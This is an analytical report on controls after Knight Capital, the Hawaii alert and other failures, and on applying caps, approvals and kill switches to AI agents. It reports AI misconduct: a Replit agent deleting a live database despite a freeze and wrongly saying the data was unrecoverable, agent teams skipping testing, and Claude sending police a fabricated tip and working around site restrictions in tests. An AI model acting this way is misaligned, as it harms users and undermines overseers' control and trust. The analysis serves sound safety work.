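This is a good objection to the claim that the technician should have copied the file, since that claim does nothing to prevent the next slip. The objection is weaker against a claim about a machine, because a cap on orders works the same way whatever anyone was thinking. Hindsight can still make a particular cap look obvious, so a fair comparison should also count the burden a control would impose on ordinary days.

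### Knight with other people's controls

A capital limit linked to the router would almost certainly have saved Knight, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed. With a $100 million cap, the loss would have been roughly $7 million, close to the $7.5 million that the firm lost in October 2011 and easily survived.

Price bands would have helped other investors more than Knight. In 75 of the 154 stocks, the SEC found, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the volume and helped to move the price by over 5%. Some investors paid too much as a result, and others got a bargain. But LULD measures a price against its average over the last five minutes, so it reacts to speed. If the price drifts steadily and trades arrive evenly, the average lags about two and a half minutes behind, and the published reference price can be another 1% out of date. For a large company with a 5% band, the drift *r* that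 just reaches the band is:

2.5*r* + 1% = 5%, so *r* = 1.6% per minute

A 10% move spread evenly over Knight's 45 minutes is about 0.2% per minute, far too slow to trigger a pause. The actual moves were less even, and Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said in a statement reported by CMS that the single-stock circuit breakers did halt some stocks that day. Knight still lost $460 million because its router could keep trading every stock that had not been halted.

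Knight already installed its code in stages, so requiring staged installation would not have stopped the failure. Gradually increasing the number of orders that used the code would have worked much better. Power Peg processed 212 parent orders, and if Knight had let through only two at first, a proportional loss would have been about $4 million.

Even then, restoring the previous version, the usual response to a failed stage, would have been dangerous. Knight's staff did this on seven servers and spread the fault to all of them. Kitchen Soap describes this as an unsurprising thing to try, and most engineers would probably agree. An automatic rollback would have spread the fault faster. Disconnecting the router first would have been safer, because staff would not have needed to know which version was good.

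The second sign-off that Hawaii adopted might also have prevented Knight's failure, by revealing the server the technician had missed. The engineer who writes the blog Kitchen Soap doubted that reviews guarantee safety. He cited the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who had told an SEC meeting that NASA spent $100 million a year maintaining the Space Shuttle's code and reviewers still found gaps. But proving that a spacecraft's software is correct is much harder than checking that eight servers hold the same file. A short program could have compared them, provided it checked the servers and not the technician's list.

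### Hawaii and the limits of a second opinion

Hawaii chose its main remedy before it knew the cause of the false alert. On the day of the alert, the head of its emergency agency, Vern Miyagi, announced a two-person rule and described the error as basically an errant mouse-click, Fortune (2018) reported. Seventeen days later, the FCC revealed that the employee had believed an attack was coming, according to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* (2018). Miyagi's rule suited an accidental click, but the employee had sent the alert because of that mistaken belief.

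Hawaii's later rule requiring two people to issue an alert would probably have stopped the false alert, since other workers understood that the call was an exercise, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills*. That was partly luck, because everyone in the room had heard a recording with the words "this is not a drill".

Requiring a second officer to sign off on an alert helps less when both officers are likely to make the same mistake. If each has a 10% chance of mistaking a drill for an attack, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong 1% of the time. But if half of each officer's mistakes come from something they both hear, such as a misleading recording, both will be wrong slightly more than 5% of the time. In its final report, the FCC advised agencies not to use "this is not a drill" in practice sessions. Dropping the phrase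 removes a shared source of error, which may help as much as requiring the second signature.

CrowdStrike's automated check had the same weakness. The validator used the same 21-field definition as the rule it was checking, so it missed that the definition didn't match the sensor. A second employee relying on the validator's result would have approved the file too. Staged release would have prevented most of the damage because it tests a file on real machines instead of checking it against the specification again.

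None of the controls that limit how far an error spreads works well for missile alerts. An agency can't warn 1% of the state first, and a cap on the number of recipients would defeat the purpose of a real warning. Comparing the system's inputs with its outputs would have stopped Knight, but it wouldn't have caught Hawaii's false alert, because the software sent exactly the message the officer selected. Alerts therefore depend far more on permissions and prior checks than trading or software do.

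Reporting rules would not have stopped any of the four failures, since a report comes after the harm. Reports can prevent a repeat only if somebody acts on them, as Ontario's slow correction of its false nuclear alert showed. Electronic trading also lacks an independent investigator. An engineer noted on the blog Kitchen Soap that in US aviation, one agency regulates and another investigates accidents. Trading has only the SEC, whose task in Knight's case was to identify breaches of its rules.

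### Do regulators fix only the last cause?

After its $7.5 million error in October 2011, Knight Capital repaired the system that had used test data but added no way to detect whether its other systems were relying on stale data. It therefore did not fully fix the original cause, and it did not consider what else could send bad orders.

One explanation is that people's "if only" thoughts tend to settle on somebody's action, and people then stay focused on it. For *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim ran experiments in which people planned remedies after an accident. Many of those who had first completed an "if only" thought chose remedies aimed at human error, even in a setting where such remedies otherwise had little appeal. Hawaii's agency followed this pattern when it blamed a mouse-click and added a second person within hours.

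Regulators have a more mixed record. The market access rule was broad enough to cover a cause it did not mention. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* points out that the SEC used it to charge Knight over poor control of software releases, a subject similar to that of Regulation SCI, which was then only a proposal. After Knight's loss, Schapiro said the SEC had no concrete plans to change the rules on cancelling trades, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. The FCC's 2018 order arguably fell short in Hawaii's case. It hardly addressed the cause of the false alert, because most of it dated from a proposal made two years before the alert.

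Regulators seem to choose numerical limits in response to the most recent failure. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* explains that the exchanges lowered the thresholds for market-wide circuit breakers because the fall on 6 May 2010 had not reached the old ones. Circuit breakers are a general safeguard against steep market declines, but that day's events influenced much of the choice of thresholds.

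On balance, the charge fits companies better than regulators. A company has one broken system to repair and customers demanding a fix, while a regulator has to write more general rules because they cover hundreds of firms whose systems it has never seen. That generality makes the rules vague, which lets firms such as Merrill Lynch choose useless limits.

It's also hard to tell whether a supposed cause mattered. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, observes that investigators who find two conditions present after an accident blame those conditions without visiting the plants that had both and no accident. In his example, safety inspectors declared a chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a toxic release, then came back and called it an accident waiting to happen. To know how much Knight's lack of a second check contributed, the SEC would have needed to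 know how many other brokers also lacked one in 2012.

### Can added safeguards cause accidents?

Perrow argues more broadly that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly reaches others and leaves little room to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a department can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, four small failures combined to melt much of a reactor's core. Operators had seen three of them before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device.

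Perrow calls these system accidents and thinks they are rare. Accidents far more often happen because a part fails or somebody makes an avoidable mistake. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, apply the theory to automated markets and count firm-level collapses like Knight's among the accidents it predicts. Knight's collapse probably doesn't meet Perrow's stricter test, which requires that nobody did anything seriously wrong. The firm had left a $2 million limit unconnected and had no written procedure for releasing code to its router. The Flash Crash fits much better because most participants were following sensible rules.

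The later history of these reforms gives some support to the theory's warning about safeguards. LULD caused Berkshire Hathaway's false crash in June 2024, the auction collars on NYSE Arca prolonged the halts of August 2015, and CrowdStrike's sensor was itself a safeguard.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that good management can keep dangerous technology safe for long periods. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighters, and found staff who looked for small failures, reported them and let the person with the most expertise lead the response, regardless of rank. Min and Borch found similar habits at Tyler Capital, a London firm whose machine-learning models trade futures. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables through which the firm monitored its trading in Chicago. Trading was unaffected and a slower monitoring tool still worked,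 but Tyler Capital used its kill switch. It later hired a law firm to simulate a market disaster and the legal investigation that would follow.

This is impressive, but the decision to disconnect took almost 30 minutes, and Knight's entire failure took 45. Good habits can help a firm prepare for an error that spreads in seconds, but the firm still needs an automatic limit.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both schools. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. So we can learn little from these cases about tightly coupled systems, and if anything they support Perrow's view that coupling matters.

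They object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding spare parts and extra protective devices. They accept that redundancy can backfire, as it did in 1966 when a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also simplify a system, loosen its connections or limit the consequences of failure. For example, designers can give a ship the lifeboats it needs without predicting every way it might sink.

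Distinguishing between kinds of safeguard is more useful than being suspicious of all of them. A linked capital limit contains the damage from a failure. Staged release loosens coupling by putting time between updates to one group of machines and the next, and moving software out of the kernel loosens it by letting a program crash without crashing the computer. A second sign-off is redundancy, so it fails when both people make the same mistake. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) limits the consequences of a bad order, but it also tightens coupling by making every venue depend on the same published price bands. Perrow's warning about safeguards therefore applies more to LULD than to the others.

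### One wrong action, or many sensible ones

The Flash Crash differs from the other failures in a way that affects the choice of control. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the fund's algorithm sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 futures contracts, and the price collapsed. Trading then paused for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. It must therefore have sold roughly 40,000 contracts in those last six minutes, more than twice as many per minute as before.

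The trading pause during the Flash Crash ended the fall by interrupting other traders' reactions, while the sell order that had helped start it stayed in place. Price bands and market-wide circuit breakers work the same way. Capital limits, staged updates and alert sign-offs each control a single source, so they don't prevent a failure caused by many firms that each stay within their own limits.

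A limit on how many contracts the fund's algorithm could sell per minute could still have helped that afternoon. The fund's earlier sale of the same size took more than five hours, so it averaged at most 250 contracts a minute. At that pace, the algorithm would have sold about 3,000 contracts by 2:45. A limit would also have broken the feedback loop in which rising volume made the algorithm sell faster. It would have had to be automatic, because nobody at the fund would have thought the order was an error.

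Controls that protect one firm can make things worse when many firms react at once. On 6 May, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data for several stocks ran more than 20 seconds late on average, while its direct feed to trading firms was about 0.008 seconds late. Many firms' systems detected the mismatch and stopped trading. Regulators concluded that these pauses were not a dominant cause of the crash, but later researchers cited by Min and Borch dispute that. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a loss reaches a set level, carry a similar danger because each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and no firm can see the others' stop-loss orders in advance.

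Market makers are firms that receive benefits from an exchange for standing ready to buy and sell. Min and Borch suggest requiring them to stay in the market during turbulence. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement requires derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME's Amsterdam exchange has the same requirement and waives it in extreme volatility, when other traders need market makers most.

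A stricter duty to keep trading would conflict with the kill switch. Tyler Capital left the market in 2017 because it could no longer monitor its own system properly, and forcing such a firm to keep trading would risk another failure like Knight Capital's. It would be better to exempt firms whose own systems have failed, but not firms that dislike where prices are going.

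## Setting limits and approvals before an AI agent acts

The market access rule already covers AI agents that trade through a broker. No comparable rule covers agents that pay refunds, send messages or delete files, but a company that uses them can build the same kind of check itself.

### Agents with their own brokerage accounts

Robinhood opened its American brokerage to customers' AI agents on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). A customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services, and the agent can then place orders. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, about one for every 400 Robinhood customers.

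Robinhood's main safeguard is a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money the customer moves into it. A customer who deposits $1,000 sets a limit the agent can't override. Knight's $2 million account limit, by contrast, could not block an order. At launch, Robinhood's limit came close to fully capping losses, because agents could buy shares and sell the ones they had bought but could not sell short. The company planned to add options, futures and cryptocurrency, and some options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

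Despite this separation, a connected agent can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past orders, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. A customer who gives an agent $1,000 to trade with therefore also lets the AI company behind it see the rest of their portfolio.

At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", and customers could tell an agent to trade without asking. A later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes approval of each trade as on by default. The consumer site Finder explains that this default applies to Robinhood's own agents, and that approvals were still rolling out for agents that customers bring from elsewhere.

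Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. Nothing in the list requires the agent to run the simulation first. Robinhood may well repeat the checks when the order arrives, but if a warning appears only in the simulation, an agent that skips the simulation won't receive it.

Customers receive a notification of every trade and can disconnect an agent with one tap, but disconnecting it may not cancel an order already sent. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing an unreleased version of the company's own agent, warns that switching the agent off does not cancel orders Robinhood has received.

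Robinhood's disclosures state that customers assume all risk for orders placed by outside agents, and that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" those agents.

### What the broker must still check

Those terms divide losses between Robinhood and its customer, but they can't waive the market access rule. The broker that sends an order to an exchange must still run the rule's credit, price, size and duplicate checks, whether or not it knows that an agent wrote the order. If Robinhood passes the order to another firm that trades on the exchange, that firm has to run the checks.

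The rule protects brokers and markets better than it protects the customer. Suppose an agent with $5,000 keeps buying and selling the same stock, in an account that lets it reuse the proceeds at once, and loses 0.1% on each round trip to the gap between bids and offers. After 1,000 round trips the account holds:

$5,000 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ $1,840

Each order is small, affordable and close to the market price. A duplicate check might miss the pattern too, because purchases alternate with sales. A cap on trades per day or a daily loss limit would catch it. A $250 loss limit would stop the agent after 52 round trips.

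Robinhood's separate account limits the total amount the agent can lose, which is the most important protection. But a customer willing to risk $5,000 over a year may not be willing to lose most of it in an afternoon.

### Do the existing rules suffice?

American regulators have mostly answered that existing rules apply to AI. In May 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that it is a mistake to think AI requires an entirely new set of regulations. He accepted that errors could spread alarmingly fast if many firms adopt the same tools, but held to the existing principle that firms are responsible for the results of the tools they deploy.

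In *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which supervises brokers, likewise describes its rules as technologically neutral. It warns that an agent may act beyond the authority its user meant to give, and suggests that firms consider where a person should review the agent's work and how to restrict what it can do. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA blog post from January 2026, Ruppert listed trade execution among the uses of agents that firms were starting to explore, and added that the post created no new requirements.

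CFTC staff similarly reminded firms in December 2024 that existing requirements apply when they use AI, according to Husch Blackwell lawyers writing on LexBlog.

The market access rule works well for runaway orders. Its checks depend on what an order would do, so a check for duplicates works as well against an AI agent as against Power Peg. A rule written specifically for agents would have to define them, and the definition would probably be out of date within a year or two.

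Seven House Democrats, including Foster and Sherman (2026), were less satisfied. In June 2026 they sent the SEC 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether the agency had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size, whether a broker's duties shrink when the customer chooses an outside agent, and whether Congress needs to pass a law. A post on a personal blog, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), reported no public reply as of 13 August.

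The blog also identifies a weakness in Atkins's principle. If a broker builds an agent and offers it to customers, the broker has clearly deployed it. At Robinhood, though, the broker may supply only the account, while an AI company supplies the model and the customer connects the two. It isn't obvious which of them deployed the tool.

The Husch Blackwell lawyers identify two more gaps. It is unclear whether an agent's developer counts as an investment adviser or a broker, and the SEC may have to decide this case by case. The ban on spoofing, which is placing orders while intending to cancel them, also depends on intent, and if an agent places and withdraws orders by its own logic, there may be no person who had that intent.

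Most of these gaps concern who pays or who is guilty after something goes wrong. The law already makes the broker with market access responsible for stopping a bad order beforehand, but it doesn't protect the customer against many small bad trades. The SEC or FINRA could fix this fairly simply by requiring brokers to offer limits on order size, daily trades and daily losses in any account that an agent trades. The customer would set the limits and the broker would enforce them, without anyone first having to decide who deployed the agent.

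Such limits would do little to address Foster and Sherman's concern that agents built on similar data may all trade the same way. If 70,000 agents each sold $2,000 of one stock on the same news, they would sell $140 million of it, and every order could pass its broker's checks. The price bands would have to handle that selling, as they do when people panic together.

Some supporters of existing rules also want changes. At a March roundtable held by FSOC (2026), the council of US financial regulators, participants asked examiners to apply current regulations consistently to AI. Some also wanted regulators to update what they expect of human review when firms use agents. In Britain, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. It therefore addresses the companies supplying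 the agents, which the American market access rule does not cover.

### Finding the last point before the action

Robinhood's launch also included a credit card for agents, which brings broker-style limits to ordinary shopping. The agent gets its own virtual card, with a spending limit that only the customer can change. The limit is enforced at payment, so it applies whether the agent buys the wrong shoes or buys the right shoes 50 times.

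The same idea works for other actions. The designer traces the action from the agent to its effect and finds the last point that the company controls. When an agent pays a refund, for example, it sends a request to the company's refund program, which instructs a payment provider to move the money. The refund program's outgoing instruction is the last point the company controls, so the check belongs there. If the check ran only on the agent's request, a fault in the refund program could still send one approved refund 1,000 times. Knight's checks failed because its system generated the extra orders after the checks had run.

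The check must also be outside the agent's control. A prompt instruction such as "never refund more than $100" is at best a soft limit, because the model can overlook, misinterpret or fail to follow it. A separate program should hold the payment provider password and apply the limits. The agent should be able to send requests to that program but not change its settings. If the agent has the password and can write code, it can bypass the check even if no one intended it to.

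Then the designer looks for other ways the agent could get around the limit. An agent that can't pay a large refund may still be able to issue store credit, or email the accounts department and ask a person to pay. Each route needs its own limit, or the agent shouldn't have access to it.

A check sometimes can't calculate the value it needs. Citigroup's system lost its price feed in 2022 and kept running with a price of -1. A refund program that can't find the original order should withhold the refund and pass the request to a person.

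### Choosing what to measure

Brokers measure value, number, speed and repetition. With some adjustment, the same measures fit other kinds of action:

| Measure | Refunds | Messages | Deleting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Dollars per refund and per hour | Number of files attached | Records or gigabytes removed |
| Count and rate | Refunds per minute | Messages per hour | Deletion commands per hour |
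| Duplicates | A second refund on one order | The same text sent again | The same command run on folder after folder |
| Recipient or target | An account other than the one that paid | Addresses outside the company | Live data and backups |

Imagine an online shop whose agent normally pays about 20 refunds an hour, averaging $40 each. One night a fault makes it pay ten $40 refunds a second. In 45 minutes, the time Knight's router ran, it would pay out:

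10 × $40 × 2,700 seconds = $1.08 million

A refund cap of $2,000 an hour stops the agent after five seconds and 50 refunds. The cap is two and a half times the shop's normal $800 an hour, so it should rarely interfere with real customers.

How the cap is applied matters more than the exact figure. If it counts only payments that the provider has confirmed, and confirmation takes 30 seconds, the count reaches $2,000 after 35 seconds, when the agent has already sent $14,000. The program therefore has to count each refund as soon as it is sent, just as a broker has to count orders that are still open. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent with a separate cap for each, together they can send $20,000. A single cap on the payment account avoids this.

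If the cap resets every hour and the fault begins at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the agent can pay out $2,000 an hour until someone arrives at 8 a.m. on Monday, a total of $124,000 over 62 hours. It would be better for the program to block all further refunds once the cap is reached, until a named person turns it back on. European rules require this kind of shutoff when a trading strategy repeats itself too often.

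A cap also misses errors that lose money slowly. If the agent adds $10 to every refund, the shop loses $200 an hour while the agent's refund total stays at $1,000, half the cap. The program can catch this error on full refunds by comparing each refund with what the customer paid for the order. The SEC suggested the same kind of comparison for Knight's router. The comparison is also a better limit than any fixed amount because nobody has to choose a number.

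The designer must then decide which limits are hard and which a person can raise. A refund larger than the original payment, a second full refund on one order and the deletion of a backup are almost never legitimate, so the system can always block them. An unusually busy hour may be legitimate, for instance after the shop recalls a product. The cap should still block the agent then, but a person can raise it for the day. The higher cap should have an expiry date so that it doesn't stay in place for two years, as Citigroup's pandemic threshold did.

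Soft limits need particular care with agents. A warning can work on a trader because the trader may stop and think. An agent may treat the warning as one more step in finishing its task, so the company should assume that an agent able to dismiss the warning will do so.

### A live database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software founders, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it.

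Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. It would also add a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes but not make them, and would make it easier to restore data from a backup.

Lemkin gave his order to stop in the conversation, where the agent could ignore it. Separating the databases removes the agent's access to live data, so it can't delete that data even if it misreads an instruction, has a bug or receives a malicious message. Of the changes Replit announced, separation does the most to prevent different failures in the future.

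The case also shows how easily a designer can set a limit on the wrong quantity. A limit of ten deletion commands an hour would not have helped, because one command can erase an entire database. The limit has to apply to the number of records a command would remove, which the database can usually calculate before running it.

Separation alone doesn't help when an agent needs to change live data. A company could give the agent a password that lets it add and edit records but not delete whole tables, and require a person to approve anything that affects more than, say, 100 records.

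### Approval by a person

A person who approves an agent's actions can catch errors that no numerical limit would, such as an undeserved refund or an order for the wrong stock, but only while paying attention.

The time spent approving trades adds up quickly. Under Robinhood's terms for employee testers, its agent can run an automated task as often as every minute. The main US trading day lasts 390 minutes. If each run proposed one trade and the customer took 20 seconds to read it, approving them all would take 2 hours and 10 minutes a day. Few customers would keep that up. The rest would start tapping "approve" without reading, or turn approvals off.

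Citigroup's $444 billion basket is good evidence that people ignore prompts when they see too many. The trader, a professional with a great deal at stake, clicked past both a long list of warnings and the window that showed the basket's true value. A customer approving a $50 purchase on a phone will probably be no more careful.

The remedy is to ask for approval rarely. If a larger shop pays 400 refunds a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one, approving them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If only refunds above $150 need approval, and those are 3% of the total, the clerk checks 12 a day in six minutes. The other 388 go through without approval, within the hard limits.

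Once the agent has learned that refunds above $150 wait for a clerk, it may split a $300 refund into three parts to stay under the threshold. Splitting isn't necessarily an attempt to deceive. Citigroup's own staff, for example, split an order in 2018 to fit it under an exchange's limit. The program should therefore use the total refunded on an order to decide whether to ask a clerk.

The clerk also needs to see the customer's own message and the order record, because an agent's summary, such as "customer received damaged item, refund due", repeats any mistake the agent has made. A second officer in Hawaii would have needed to hear the recorded call for the same reason. The approval should apply only to the exact refund on the screen. If the amount or the recipient changes between the click and the payment, the program should ask again. If the clerk doesn't answer, the refund should wait.

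### Approval by a second agent

Recent evidence on teams of AI agents is discouraging, but many developers will find it attractive to have a second agent check refunds. It doesn't get tired, and it can check 400 refunds in the time a clerk needs for one.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one experiment, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their two goals, catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, could not both be met. In the team, one agent managed the project and the other eight each wrote a part of the program. The researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times with each model.

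With three of the models, programs built by teams of agents missed far more sepsis patients than programs built by a single agent. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 points lower for teams of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. For the two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less.

The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because their agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it, since the fault often lay outside the part they had been assigned. Across all five models, single agents did 24 points better on average. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

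They then added reviewers. In some teams each coder had a dedicated reviewer, in others the coders reviewed one another, and in others the manager reviewed everything. Some reviewers had instructions to look specifically for safety problems. None of these arrangements reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. The best arrangement made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and had the manager write a safety document for everyone. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team.

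These agents were writing software, not approving individual payments. The experiment also forced them to choose between safety and cost, a choice that an agent checking refunds may never face. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller (3 to 17 points), and the agents' failure to take responsibility explained them less well. All the models came from one company. The study is therefore indirect evidence about second-agent approval, but it is a clear reason not to assume that a reviewer makes a team safe.

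A company that uses a second agent should make that agent alone responsible for the outcome, let it block the action, and give it the original records to check against. Using a different model for the second agent would also help, because two copies of the same model may misread a complaint in the same way, much as CrowdStrike's validator shared a mistaken definition with the file it was checking. The company would still need the hourly cap, which works even if both agents are wrong.

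### Actions with no size and no gatekeeper

The main objection to using trading controls as a model for AI agents is that trading is unusually easy to limit. Every order has a price and a quantity, and it has to pass through a broker. Many of the worst things an agent could do have no quantity that a limit could usefully cap and no intermediary who could check them first.

Limits on amount and rate would not stop a single harmful action. Hawaii's false alert was one message. An agent could likewise email a confidential contract to a competitor in one message, or make a million files unreadable by deleting one encryption key.

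The objection is correct about those limits, but restricting the "recipient or target", as in the table above, still helps. A company can let an agent write freely to colleagues and to customers who have written first, and hold messages to anyone else for approval. It can deny the agent access to encryption keys and backups. These permissions depend on somebody working out beforehand which targets are dangerous. They also make the agent less useful, because a sales agent that can write only to existing customers won't find many new ones.

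Permissions will also fail to prevent some harms. An agent may give a customer dangerous advice in an ordinary reply to an approved address. Limits applied when the agent acts can't separate that reply from a safe one, so the company has to rely on the model's own behaviour and on someone reading a sample of its messages, or not use an agent for that job.

The legal half of the objection is harder to answer. In trading, the SEC can always hold a broker responsible, but an AI agent can delete a file on a company's own server without going through any such intermediary. The company may have to pay for the damage under ordinary contract or negligence law. That liability gives it a reason to be careful but doesn't require it to check the agent's actions beforehand.

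Three groups could plausibly control what an AI agent is allowed to do. AI developers know most about the model but don't know how many refunds a particular shop normally pays and don't control its payment system. Payment companies, email services and cloud hosts are well placed to block an action, whichever agent requested it, but can't easily tell what their customer intended. The business using the agent knows what is normal and holds the passwords.

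In 2010 the SEC left brokers responsible for setting limits but let them use exchanges' tools, which is a useful model for AI agents. A business that uses agents should be mainly responsible for limiting them, and its payment, email and cloud suppliers should provide the tools to do so. This would suit a bank or a large shop, which has staff who can set a cap and maintain it.

It suits individuals much less well. Someone who connects an agent to a brokerage or email account has no risk department and may never open the settings. The service provider is better placed to set limits for these customers, because it can switch on sensible limits for everyone and let customers raise them. Robinhood turns on approvals by default for its own agents, but the agents that customers bring from outside, which it says it does not supervise, need that default at least as much.

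## Stopping, containing and reporting an AI agent's error

Limits and approvals will miss some of an agent's errors. The damage then depends on how soon somebody stops the agent, how many other agents have the same fault, whether anyone can undo the action, and how quickly the people affected find out.

### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page described the murder and had a form for tips. In the message, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes, the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description.

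Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only those somebody thought of. Software that let the model read outside websites but not send them anything would have blocked the tip, even though nobody had thought of police forms.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, after 72 days, and notified the department nine or ten days later, on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

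Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. It attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping, though it thought the tip was just sample text for the task. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

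Anthropic built tools that blocked all the described cases when it tried them, though this doesn't show that they would block a new one. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. Cutting access prevents any error on an outside website, whatever its cause. It also makes testing less realistic, since a model may behave differently on a live page than on a saved copy, so it suits a temporary stop better than a permanent rule. Unlike Knight, Anthropic disconnected its tests before it had finished repairing them.

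### A kill switch for AI trading

At a European Central Bank conference in Portugal on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). These would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

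Breeden offered this as a subject for research and gave no threshold or design. It was still a change of tone. The Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough, Seers wrote for Reuters in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. In January, a committee of MPs had criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. By 30 September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

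Breeden was concerned that agents might respond similarly to the same trigger and amplify a fall in prices. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for research and other low-risk tasks, but Breeden thought that could change quickly. In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion between agents and a loss of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee's assessment that month also covered interactions between agents at different institutions.

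Market-wide circuit breakers already stop trading whatever the cause, so they would also work in a panic caused by AI. A separate breaker for AI is worth building only if it can do something more, and the most useful addition would be to cut off the faulty model while everyone else keeps trading. To do that, an exchange would need to know which orders came from that model. Under MiFID II, trading firms already label orders with a code for the algorithm behind them, but the code identifies only one firm's algorithm. Ten firms could build their algorithms on the same AI model without the exchange knowing.

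Somebody would also have to decide within minutes that a model was at fault rather than bad news. Citigroup's trader took more than three minutes to trace and cancel a basket they had entered themselves. Tracing a fault across ten firms would take longer, and an ordinary price-based halt would probably come first.

AI agents might also worsen the rush to sell before a halt. An agent that has read the exchange's rules can work out that it should sell before prices reach the halt threshold, and other agents built on the same model may reach that conclusion at the same moment. Nobody has shown this happening in a real market, but the possibility strengthens the case for short pauses, as in limit up-limit down.

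### Simulating a market of AI investors

The Bank of England is trying to find out how likely such herding is. In April it told MPs that it was testing for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June it joined Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in a simulation described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026).

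The project simulates a market with two kinds of artificial asset manager. One follows fixed rules, and the other uses a large language model, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers control the conditions and compare how the managers interpret information, divide their money among investments and respond to constraints over time. They want to know what makes the managers' decisions more or less alike.

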